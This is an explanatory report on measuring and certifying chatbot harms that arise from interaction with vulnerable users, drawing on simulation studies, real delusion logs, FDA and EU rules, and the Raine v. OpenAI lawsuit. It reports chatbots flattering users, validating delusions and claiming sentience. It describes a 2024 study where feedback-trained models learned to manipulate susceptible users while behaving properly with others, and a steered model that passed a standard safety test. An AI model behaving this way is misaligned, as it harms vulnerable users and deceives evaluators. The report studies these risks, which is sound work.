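After one exchange, the agreeable model is worse by 0.06 for careful users and 0.30 for trusting ones, an interaction effect of 0.24. After five exchanges, the differences are 0.37 and 3.77, and the interaction effect is 3.40. A test of only the first reply would rank the two models correctly but greatly understate how much worse the agreeable model is for trusting users.

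Real suspicion would hardly grow so steadily, but the interaction effect can grow in the same way whenever the model and user amplify each other.

### Technological folie à deux

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a user and a chatbot can fall into a similar loop. People tend to favour information that confirms their beliefs. Chatbots tend to agree with users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement. The user's strengthened belief then becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply.

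Dohnány and colleagues also expect an interaction effect, in which the loop is more dangerous for people with certain mental health conditions. For example, people with psychosis are more likely to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer.

They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, who thought that the team had deliberately left them out of lunch. Another copy played the chatbot and was told to take one of six attitudes, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user (a coefficient of 0.37), and the reverse was also true (0.45). Both estimates control for how paranoid the same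 speaker had been earlier.

The simulation shows that GPT-4o-mini matches its replies to a paranoid user's messages, but it can't show that a person would become more paranoid, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated user had no belief to strengthen and no colleague to ask about the lunch. Because the same model played both parts, the two coefficients may both measure GPT-4o-mini's tendency to continue in the tone of the text before it. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to encourage paranoia, so the average is weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

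### Replacing one message

Changing a message and rerunning the conversation gives better evidence of cause than watching which messages follow which. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with SIM-VAIL, in which simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities try to draw out harmful replies. In each of 518 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, and they ran two experiments on these conversations.

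In the first experiment, a model took the user message that came just before the bad reply and rewrote it in a calmer tone, keeping the person and situation the same. The chatbot then wrote new replies to both the original and calmer messages, and its replies to the calmer ones were much safer. The difference can't be due to the original reply being unusually bad by chance, because that reply wasn't part of the comparison.

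In the second experiment, the researchers kept the user's message but replaced the bad reply with a safer one. They then continued both versions of the conversation, with the simulated user still trying to make the chatbot fail. Over the next five replies, concern averaged about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale in the version with the safer reply, and the difference did not shrink significantly. The improvement was small, but it came from changing only one message.

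The first experiment suggests that the chatbot would have behaved better if the user had written something else, but that doesn't make the user responsible for the reply. The user had usually read several earlier replies by then, and those may have helped produce the message. A person in a manic episode also can't be expected to write a message as calm as the rewritten one. And a better model might have answered the original message safely, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced so few bad replies that the researchers left it out of both experiments.

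The second experiment supports attributing harm to the model, because one of its own replies made later ones worse. A company could therefore check replies and rewrite bad ones before the user sees them. But the result doesn't establish that the bad reply made later ones worse by changing the user. The safer reply replaced the original both in what the user read and in the conversation history given to the chatbot, so the chatbot may have just been staying consistent with its earlier reply. Researchers could test these explanations separately by showing the user the safer reply while leaving the original in the chatbot's input, and then doing the reverse.

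The effects in the two experiments aren't directly comparable either. The first experiment measured the reply immediately after the change, while in the second, a new message from a hostile user came between the change and the measured reply. A larger effect in the first experiment therefore isn't evidence that users contribute more than models do.

### Harmful traits over one turn and twenty

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) deliberately made models harmful to see how the harm develops, in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*. Using much the same method as Kirk and colleagues, they altered the internal activity of three open models to push them towards traits such as minimising distress, romanticising loss and reinforcing paranoia. The models answered about 2,000 single messages and took part in more than 100 conversations of 20 turns, many of them about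 a mental health crisis. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table gives the results for the milder of two steered versions.

| Model | Single message, before and after steering | 20 turns, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 → 3.3 | 3.7 → 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.5 → 3.5 | 4.6 → 2.4 |

Steering lowered the scores about twice as much in the 20-turn conversations as for single messages. Part of the drop may reflect worse writing, because steering made the two Qwen models noticeably less coherent over 20 turns. Llama's replies stayed almost as coherent as before, so its result is the most convincing.

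However, the researchers made each conversation by splitting a long message into sentences and sending them one at a time, so the user's messages did not depend on the model's replies. The result therefore shows that a harmful tendency can get worse as text accumulates, including the model's own earlier replies. The two sets of messages also differed in content, which may explain some of the gap.

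A standard safety test did not detect that the milder steered version of Llama was worse for people in distress than the original. On 520 requests for harmful content, the steered version gave unsafe answers to 0.8% and the original to 5.4%, so a buyer who relied on that test would have preferred the steered version.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who responded to the chatbot, but whose emotions escalated on a fixed schedule. In the first fifth of a conversation, the user raised a moral problem with mild detachment, and by the fourth fifth was challenging the chatbot directly. Chatbots failed more often as the user escalated, for example when their empathy weakened their ethical guidance. Because the user would have escalated even with a perfect chatbot, the study can show how chatbots handle escalation but not whether they cause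 it.

### Real conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had become caught up in delusions while using chatbots, one of whom had died by suicide. Some volunteered through a survey, others came through a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

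An AI labelled the messages and people checked a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and to imply that it was sentient. Conversations tended to continue longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could cause heavy use or result from it.

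These percentages describe conversations with people already known to have come to harm. They can't show how common such cases are, or whether the same chatbots said similar things to thousands of people who were unaffected.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same research programme to ask who was driving the delusions. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each new message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier message's influence has a starting strength and then fades. These strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

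| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Who seems to drive the delusion depends on how far ahead one looks. A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but this faded almost at once. Added up over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This is partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of the users', so they had more earlier endorsements to be consistent with.

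Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit much worse. This is evidence, though not proof, against the view that chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed the same way without them. Something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could have made a person's messages more delusional for hours at a time. An experiment could rule this out, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

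The table also divides up only the direct influences. If a chatbot's reply leads a user to write something delusional, and the chatbot then endorses the delusion, the endorsement counts as the user's influence on the chatbot. As in the lunch example, this attributes effects that began with the chatbot to the user's messages.

Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. SIM-VAIL suggests that recovery is possible, since concern rose and then fell in one of the four typical patterns its conversations followed. Testers could check for recovery without a live user by giving the model a recorded conversation that has already gone wrong and scoring what it writes next. Static tests can therefore still be useful despite the feedback between model and user, but their inputs need to include the middle of bad conversations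 as well as the beginning of ordinary ones.

### How common such conversations are

To estimate how common a problem is, researchers need conversations that they didn't select for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

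Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three serious problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). A test using a typical mix of conversations would therefore consist largely of safer ones.

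These are rates of risky conversations, not of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The true figure is probably higher, because people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would also miss a delusion that grew over weeks of separate chats.

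The three problems developed differently. When beliefs were at risk, users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most of the patterns the researchers identified got worse as the conversation continued. Feedback between user and model would produce this result, but so would a user whose beliefs were getting worse anyway. When users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages to send, the risk more often stayed level. Someone who asks "what should I text back?" 50 times may be leaving too many decisions to the model, even if the fiftieth request is no more extreme than the first. Such cases may involve little feedback but still take a long conversation to detect.

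### Models that adapt to their users

Feedback can continue after a conversation ends if the system stores information about the user. Dohnány and colleagues describe chatbots that do this and retrieve the information in later conversations. Two people who type the same question may then get different answers, because the system adds different memories to the model's input. Both people are using the same model, so testing it without the memories would not reveal the difference.

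Juneja and Lomidze (2026) note in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* that companion apps often behave differently on a new account than on one with a history. They therefore had nine simulated users, with problems such as depression or an eating disorder, chat with Replika about their childhoods, jobs and hobbies before raising anything risky. In the test that followed, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% in one scenario, where users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for what they had eaten. Since every account had a history, these figures don't show how much the history mattered, but running the same scenarios on new accounts would.

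Training on users' reactions changes the model itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), an early demonstration, Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

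Sharma and colleagues later found signs of a similar incentive with real users. Among conversations that people had submitted to Anthropic as feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model to earn more of these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. The researchers also used artificial prompts to test the kind of model that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. It sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though it had been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither result shows that a real chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users, as the models did in the 2024 experiment.

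If a model responded to certain cues from users, its behaviour would differ between users, but the rule that produced the difference would belong to the model. Testers could in principle discover the rule without any real users by sending the model those cues, but it is difficult to know what the cues are. A neutral test user would never give them, so the model would pass however many times the test was repeated.

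Testing randomly chosen users would help only if there were enough of them. If 2% of users were susceptible, a test with 50 people would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance would require 149 people. Even then, the susceptible person would have to reveal the weakness during the test, and one bad conversation among 149 could easily be mistaken for a random lapse.

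## What a safety certificate for a model can say

A safety certificate is a claim that buyers and regulators can rely on without repeating the tests behind it. The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. The table lists four claims that a certifier could make about an AI model or a system built on it.

| Certificate | Claim | Evidence needed | Could static tests be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
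| Content | The model never produces a certain kind of content | Persistent attempts to draw it out, including late in long conversations | Yes for "rarely", no for "never" |
| Average | Average harm is below a limit | Harm rates among a sample of real users, or static scores that researchers have matched to such rates | Only after the matching, and only for a known mix of users |
| Group | Harm is below a limit in every named group of users | The same evidence for each group | Only after matching in each group |
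| Use | A given system is safe for a stated use and population | Tests of the finished system with people like its intended users | No, although they can rule a system out |

A certificate that a model will not produce certain content suits material that is harmful whoever reads it, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. Testing cannot prove this claim, because testers can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, and attackers will search the rest for a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove it. An honest certifier would report how often the content appeared in testing and how hard the testers tried to get it.

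Whether a model earns a certificate based on average harm depends on who uses it. In the invented example, with a limit of 5 harms per 1,000 conversations, model A passes if fewer than 37.5% of conversations involve trusting users, and model C passes if more than a third do. Even model B, which is twice as harmful as A for everyone, passes if trusting users account for fewer than one conversation in 16. The certificate therefore has to state the mix of users, and it lapses if the mix changes.

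None of the three models would get a group certificate at that limit, because each exceeds it for one of the two groups. A group certificate holds for any mix of the named groups, but it can miss a high rate of harm among users with a combination of traits. Suppose a model causes 30 harms per 1,000 conversations with depressed users under 25 and 1 per 1,000 with everyone else. If depressed users account for a tenth of conversations with under-25s, and under-25s account for a tenth of conversations with depressed users, the model averages 3.9 harms per 1,000 conversations for each group and passes.

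### When nobody in the test comes to harm

Suppose that *n* users try a system and none comes to harm. If each had the same independent probability *p* of harm, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A trial of 600 users that finds no harms supports an upper limit of 5 harms per 1,000 users, and a trial of that size is feasible. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 users.

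If a vulnerable group makes up 1% of the public, a random sample of 30,000 people includes only about 300 of its members. If the test finds no harm, it bounds the group's rate of harm at 1 in 100. Recruiting 30,000 members at random would take a sample of about 3 million people. The group's rate can differ greatly from the overall rate, because a system that harmed 1 in 100 of this group and nobody else would have an overall rate of 1 in 10,000.

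Good systems can also fail such a test by bad luck. If one of the 30,000 users comes to harm, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial would have needed 47,000 people to support the same limit. A system whose true rate of harm was half the limit would have only a 22% chance of finishing the trial with no users harmed. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%, but it would fall to 22% if the regulator wanted no users harmed in each of five groups of 30,000.

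The calculation counts users rather than conversations, because a hundred conversations with one person are weak evidence about anyone else. It is useful only for harms that rarely happen without a chatbot. Depressive episodes are common anyway, so researchers need a comparison group to study them. If 1 person in 1,000 would suffer some harm without the chatbot, researchers would need about 540,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it to show that it adds less than 1 case per 10,000 people. They would need that many even if both groups had the same rate of harm.

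### Recruiting, simulating and monitoring

Recruiting the vulnerable group directly, for example through clinics, cuts the number of people needed from 3 million to 30,000. But clinic patients already have someone looking after them, so they may fare better than people without a diagnosis. Researchers could instead screen the public with a questionnaire. If it caught 90% of the group and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, only about 15% of the people it flagged would belong to the group. If researchers then found no harm among 30,000 flagged people, they could bound the group's rate of harm at about 1 in 1,500. Targeted recruitment also can't help with vulnerabilities that nobody has identified.

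Simulated users are a good substitute for people when testers want to find bad replies, especially to people with rare combinations of traits. But the 3/*n* bound then applies to bad replies to that simulated user, and more conversations won't correct an unrealistic simulation, such as the overly capable patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. Simulated tests can also be small where it matters. SIM-VAIL ran three conversations for each combination of chatbot and user profile, and a clean result in three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.)

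After release, a popular chatbot soon has more users than any trial could recruit, including people with vulnerabilities that nobody anticipated. But the company learns about harms only after they happen, and only about some of them. If one harm in 20 reaches the company, a record of no reported harms among 3 million users supports an upper bound of 1 in 50,000, rather than the 1 in a million the formula gives. Monitoring also usually lacks a comparison group, so it can't easily show whether a user who became ill would have become ill anyway. A company can limit the damage by widening access in stages. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a first stage of 30,000 users would produce about 30 harms, compared with about 3,000 if the company released the system to 3 million users at once.

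### Use error in medical devices

Makers of medical devices have long had to plan for users' mistakes. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a *use error* as something a user does or fails to do that meets these conditions:

- It differs from what the manufacturer expected.
- It leads to a result that the user did not expect.
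- Device failure alone did not cause that result.
- The result did or could cause harm.

The word "alone" matters for chatbots because it allows for harms that need both a faulty device and a mistaken user. The agency's diagram of hazards has an overlapping area for these harms. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to settle whether the device or the user caused a harm before trying to prevent it.

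Whether over-reliance on a chatbot would count as use error depends partly on what the maker expected users to do. Suppose a chatbot calls a dangerous symptom harmless and the user stays at home. Staying at home is a use error if the maker expected users to confirm medical answers with a doctor, but if the maker expected them to act on the answer, the device failed.

The IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the international standard IEC 62366-1 with its 2020 amendment, separates *abnormal use* from normal use, which includes both correct use and use errors. Manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks of normal use. The standard's process can identify abnormal use but does not cover reducing its risks. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, breaks the definition of abnormal use into three conditions: the user acts deliberately, the act violates normal use, and the manufacturer can hardly control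 the risk.

Ignoring a chatbot's disclaimer counts as abnormal use only if the user does so deliberately and the company has no further reasonable way to control the user's behavior through the design of the interface. A company might argue that anyone who ignores the disclaimer is using the product abnormally, since the standard's examples include deliberately disregarding safety information. But a user who never noticed the disclaimer, or forgot it after 40 messages, does not meet the first condition. The third condition is not met if the company could have prevented the harm by having the chatbot end the conversation and direct the user to emergency care.

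In a hypothetical FDA example, people read a warning to disinfect a finger before pricking it for a blood test, but skip the step because "that's just not how I do it". The agency still treats this as a use error, but accepts the remaining risk because a redesign probably wouldn't change the behaviour and the benefits of the blood-testing meter outweigh the risk of infection. In another example, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms, and the suggested remedies include reducing the false alarms. Model C's constant advice to see a doctor could similarly lead careful users to ignore that advice when they need it.

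The guidance prefers redesign to warnings, because users have to remember a warning and may not have it in front of them. If people make serious errors in a test, a manufacturer that proposes clearer instructions or more training has to provide evidence that these work. By this standard, a line of small print telling users to check important information would be a weak safeguard for a chatbot until someone had shown that people follow it.

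### Fifteen people from each group

Before selling a device whose misuse could cause serious harm, a manufacturer should have representative users try the final version in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user population, such as adults and children, or professionals and patients. Populations are distinct if they perform different tasks with the device or have characteristics likely to change how they use it. If a disease limits what patients can do, the test should include people with those limitations, such as people whose diabetes has damaged their eyesight or nerves when the device is for diabetes. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part.

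A test with 15 people can't establish a low rate of harm. If none of them makes a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The sample size of 15 comes from a 2003 study of software, in which random samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, but that figure depends on the problems being fairly common. A sample of 15 has a 79% chance of including someone who runs into a problem that affects one user in ten, and a 14% chance if the problem affects one in a hundred.

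The agency acknowledges this and describes the testing as mainly qualitative. Because the probability of a use error is hard to estimate, it tells manufacturers to give more weight to how severe the harm could be. Testers watch for errors and near misses, interview the participants, and change whatever part of the design misled them. A successful manufacturer has shown that it looked for dangerous features of the design and removed those it could. This is a weaker claim than a use certificate with a numerical limit, but the manufacturer can support it before release.

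This method is hard to apply to a general chatbot. A manufacturer can list the critical tasks for an infusion pump, such as disconnecting the patient before flushing the line, and have every participant perform them, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. A single session would also miss harms that build up over weeks. The method suits a narrower system better, such as one that only advises people whether to seek urgent care.

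### The FDA's position on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage saying that evaluators would test the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model on which companies build products. The agency also recognises that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical.

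The approach has two parts, which the agency compares to the way doctors qualify. *Benchmarking* would measure a device's medical knowledge and safety behaviour on standard tests. *Clinical confirmation* would then look for problems that benchmarks can miss, including those that arise from users or from particular groups of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the methods under consideration:

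- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- "shadow" deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output
- interactions with standardised patients
- having clinicians judge the output
- prospective studies, which follow patients as they receive care.

Only some of these methods would reveal a harm that depends on the user. Past inputs and shadow deployment provide realistic questions but can't show what anyone does with the answers, so a device could pass both and still fail as the models in the medical trial did. Standardised patients are typically actors with a prepared case, who may describe their symptoms more completely than someone who is ill. A prospective study with patients could measure the whole effect, but the agency has not specified the sample size. For rare harms, 3/*n* shows how large the sample might have to be.

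Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. This would be a reasonable trade for harms too rare for any trial to detect, but a poor one for failures that 600 users would probably reveal. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

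The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is not yet policy or even draft guidance. Comments closed on October 19, and *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports that more than 500 people and organisations sent competing advice. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. So the chatbots people ask about their symptoms have not been through this process.

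### What the EU asks of model developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the EU can start enforcing the underlying rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it covers models rather than systems, although developers should consider the systems into which a model is likely to go.

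Every developer that signs must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns the distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It seems closest to the harms that chatbot users report, and its definition mentions conversations of several turns, but it does not clearly cover a chatbot that strengthens one lonely user's delusions when nobody is targeting anyone.

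Developers must also look for other risks and should draw on examples that include public mental health. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer could argue that excessive agreement with users fails the first condition, because it also occurs in smaller and older models.

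The Code also leaves much of the choice of methods to the developer. It lists research with members of vulnerable groups as an optional way to gather background information. In another list, it includes trials of how much a model increases people's abilities, alongside question sets and simulations. For most risks, the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days to design, run and analyse their tests. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for four weeks, which would take up all 20 days and leave no time to recruit people or analyse the results.

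Developers then decide whether the risks are acceptable, using levels they define mainly by what the model can do, plus a safety margin. They don't have to show that harm is below a numerical limit, on average or in any group of users. The outcome is closest to a content certificate, since it concerns what the model could produce or do.

The Code is stricter once a model is in use. Developers must monitor the model, including inside their own products. If they learn that its involvement led to someone's death, directly or indirectly, they normally have 10 days to report it, along with what they know of the chain of events. They must also report a root cause analysis, including the user's inputs and the model's outputs. Developers may therefore have to report a single user's death even if they never assessed the risk to people like that user.

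The Code lets a developer skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks. That condition makes sense for help with weapons, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous. It works poorly for users' well-being, because a less capable model can give worse advice or agree more readily with a delusion. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring that the developer know of no difference in the model's tendencies that would foreseeably increase the risk.

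### What developers' own tests can support

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. Suppose that a card reports no harmful replies to 1,000 messages written to resemble those of people in distress. This result supports an upper bound of 3 harmful replies per 1,000 such messages. It doesn't bound harm per user, because someone in distress may send hundreds of messages, and the model may respond differently to the last than to the first. Even if each reply independently had a 0.3% chance of being harmful, a user who sent 300 messages would have about a 59% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

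Developers have also taken part in larger studies, such as the trial by Fang and colleagues. If none of its 981 participants had suffered a particular serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of that harm would be about 1 in 330. That would be useful evidence that the harm isn't common, but at that rate a service with 100 million users could still harm about 300,000 of them.

By contrast, Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude gives a precise rate of risky conversations, but doesn't measure harm. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% of its value if we ignore labelling errors. A developer could study the link between such conversations and harm by asking a sample of consenting users about their health, and comparing those who had such conversations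 with similar people who didn't.

### Certifying the model or the system

Companies can build many products on one model, and if the model gives dangerous advice about chest pain, all of those products may do the same. Usually only the model's developer can retrain it, and MedTech Dive notes that device makers may not know how another company's model works. Testing the model once also avoids repeating the tests for every product.

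Certifying models also has a statistical advantage. Suppose that 200 products use the same model and each has 3,000 users, none of whom has come to harm. Each company alone can show only that its rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. If the developer combines the records, the data from all 600,000 users support an average rate below 1 in 200,000 across the products. This average can't establish that every product is that safe, but the combined records could reveal a rare fault in the model that no single company would notice.

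The case for certifying systems begins with a claim in *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) that most real-world AI harms come from risks in how people and AI interact, while safety evaluations focus mainly on the model. The study examined how practitioners imagine harm, so it assumed this claim and did not test it. Experiments that kept the model the same provide stronger support. In SymptomAI, changing only a chatbot's instructions made its diagnoses considerably more accurate, yet a certificate for the model would have covered both versions. A hospital needs to know about the system it is buying, as the dispute over whether safety is a property of the model suggested.

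A system's certificate can lapse even if its maker changes nothing, because the supplier may update the model. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that FDA guidance from May 2026 lets the maker of a modified device give reasons for not repeating its tests with users, if it has objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. A static test could supply some of that evidence for an updated chatbot, provided that earlier research had matched the test's scores to what happened to users.

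In its discussion paper, the FDA also raises the possibility of a voluntary file in which a developer would give the agency information about its model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and each device's maker would still have to show that the device was safe. This division of work is sensible because the developer knows the model and can report changes to it, while the device's maker knows who will use the device and for what. The company behind a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT controls both the model and the system, so it has little excuse for testing only the model.

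### The burden on vulnerable people

A group certificate requires someone to find members of the group, record what makes them vulnerable and expose them to a system that may harm them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), a position paper, warns that using deeper personalisation to uncover harms could burden marginalised users with more work and greater loss of privacy than other users. It also objects to defining harm for a whole group, since members may disagree about what harms them.

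Sampling could burden small groups far more than the general population. In a country with 50 million adults, a group that makes up 1% of them has 500,000 members. A test with 30,000 members would involve 6% of the group, whereas a test with 30,000 randomly chosen adults would involve 0.06% of all adults. If developers tested ten models a year, each on different members, they would need 60% of the group annually. Tests on that scale are unrealistic even if every member is willing.

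Leaving these people out also puts them at risk, because they would then encounter the faults after release, without having agreed to a test and without a researcher watching for signs of trouble. Regulators can reduce the burden by testing with simulated users first, so volunteers try only systems that have passed, and by accepting looser limits before release. A limit of 5 per 1,000 would require 600 volunteers from the group instead of 30,000.

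The position paper proposes giving users and communities ongoing ways to describe harms as they encounter them. This lets people define harm for themselves and decide what to disclose, and their reports could uncover problems that no tester had listed. Reporting still takes their time, though, and a collection of complaints can't establish a rate because it doesn't include the number of users who had nothing to report.

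Testing a model's safety for a group doesn't always require identifying the group's members when they use it. If one model is safer for every group tested, a company can give it to everyone without asking about anyone's health. Privacy is harder to protect when safety depends on adapting to the person. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, advice for highly vulnerable users received better safety ratings when the question included facts about their circumstances. Someone who would rather not tell a chatbot about a debt or an illness may therefore get less suitable advice.

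## How liability law divides harm between maker and user

A court has to decide whether a product hurt one particular person and who should pay, whereas a safety certifier estimates how often a system will hurt people. American injury law has no single rule for dividing harm between a product and its user, so judges and juries apply several doctrines, each to part of the question. A user's vulnerability can help the user under one doctrine and the maker under another. Most of these doctrines are state law, and California's matter most here because OpenAI has its headquarters there and many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in the state's courts.

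### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (2025) that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed that August alleges that he started using the chatbot for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to the complaint, ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. His parents call his death the predictable result of OpenAI's design choices for GPT-4o. They list a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations and round-the-clock availability. Some of these, such as memory, are features of the system rather than the model.

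In the complaint, the parents allege both a defective design and a failure to warn, each under strict liability and under negligence. Only negligence requires the maker to have been careless.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the platform. No jury has ruled on either side's account.

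In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case to 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. Lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs had asked for this, arguing that the suits differed in their facts but concerned the same product and even the same version of it. OpenAI supported the request, and Raine's father opposed it.

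Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the coordinated cases and chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). There were about two dozen suits in July, and lawyers expected 50 or more and a process that could take years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The cases were still pending on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

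### Two tests for a defective design

California courts have two tests for a defective design, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-benefit test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater.

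The Raine family relies on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test may suit their case well because most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, whoever is using it, so the family wouldn't need to show that the average user comes to harm. But ordinary consumers may have no clear expectation about whether an agreeable chatbot will deepen someone's delusion over several weeks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited that test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should have been. Other cases use the risk-benefit test.

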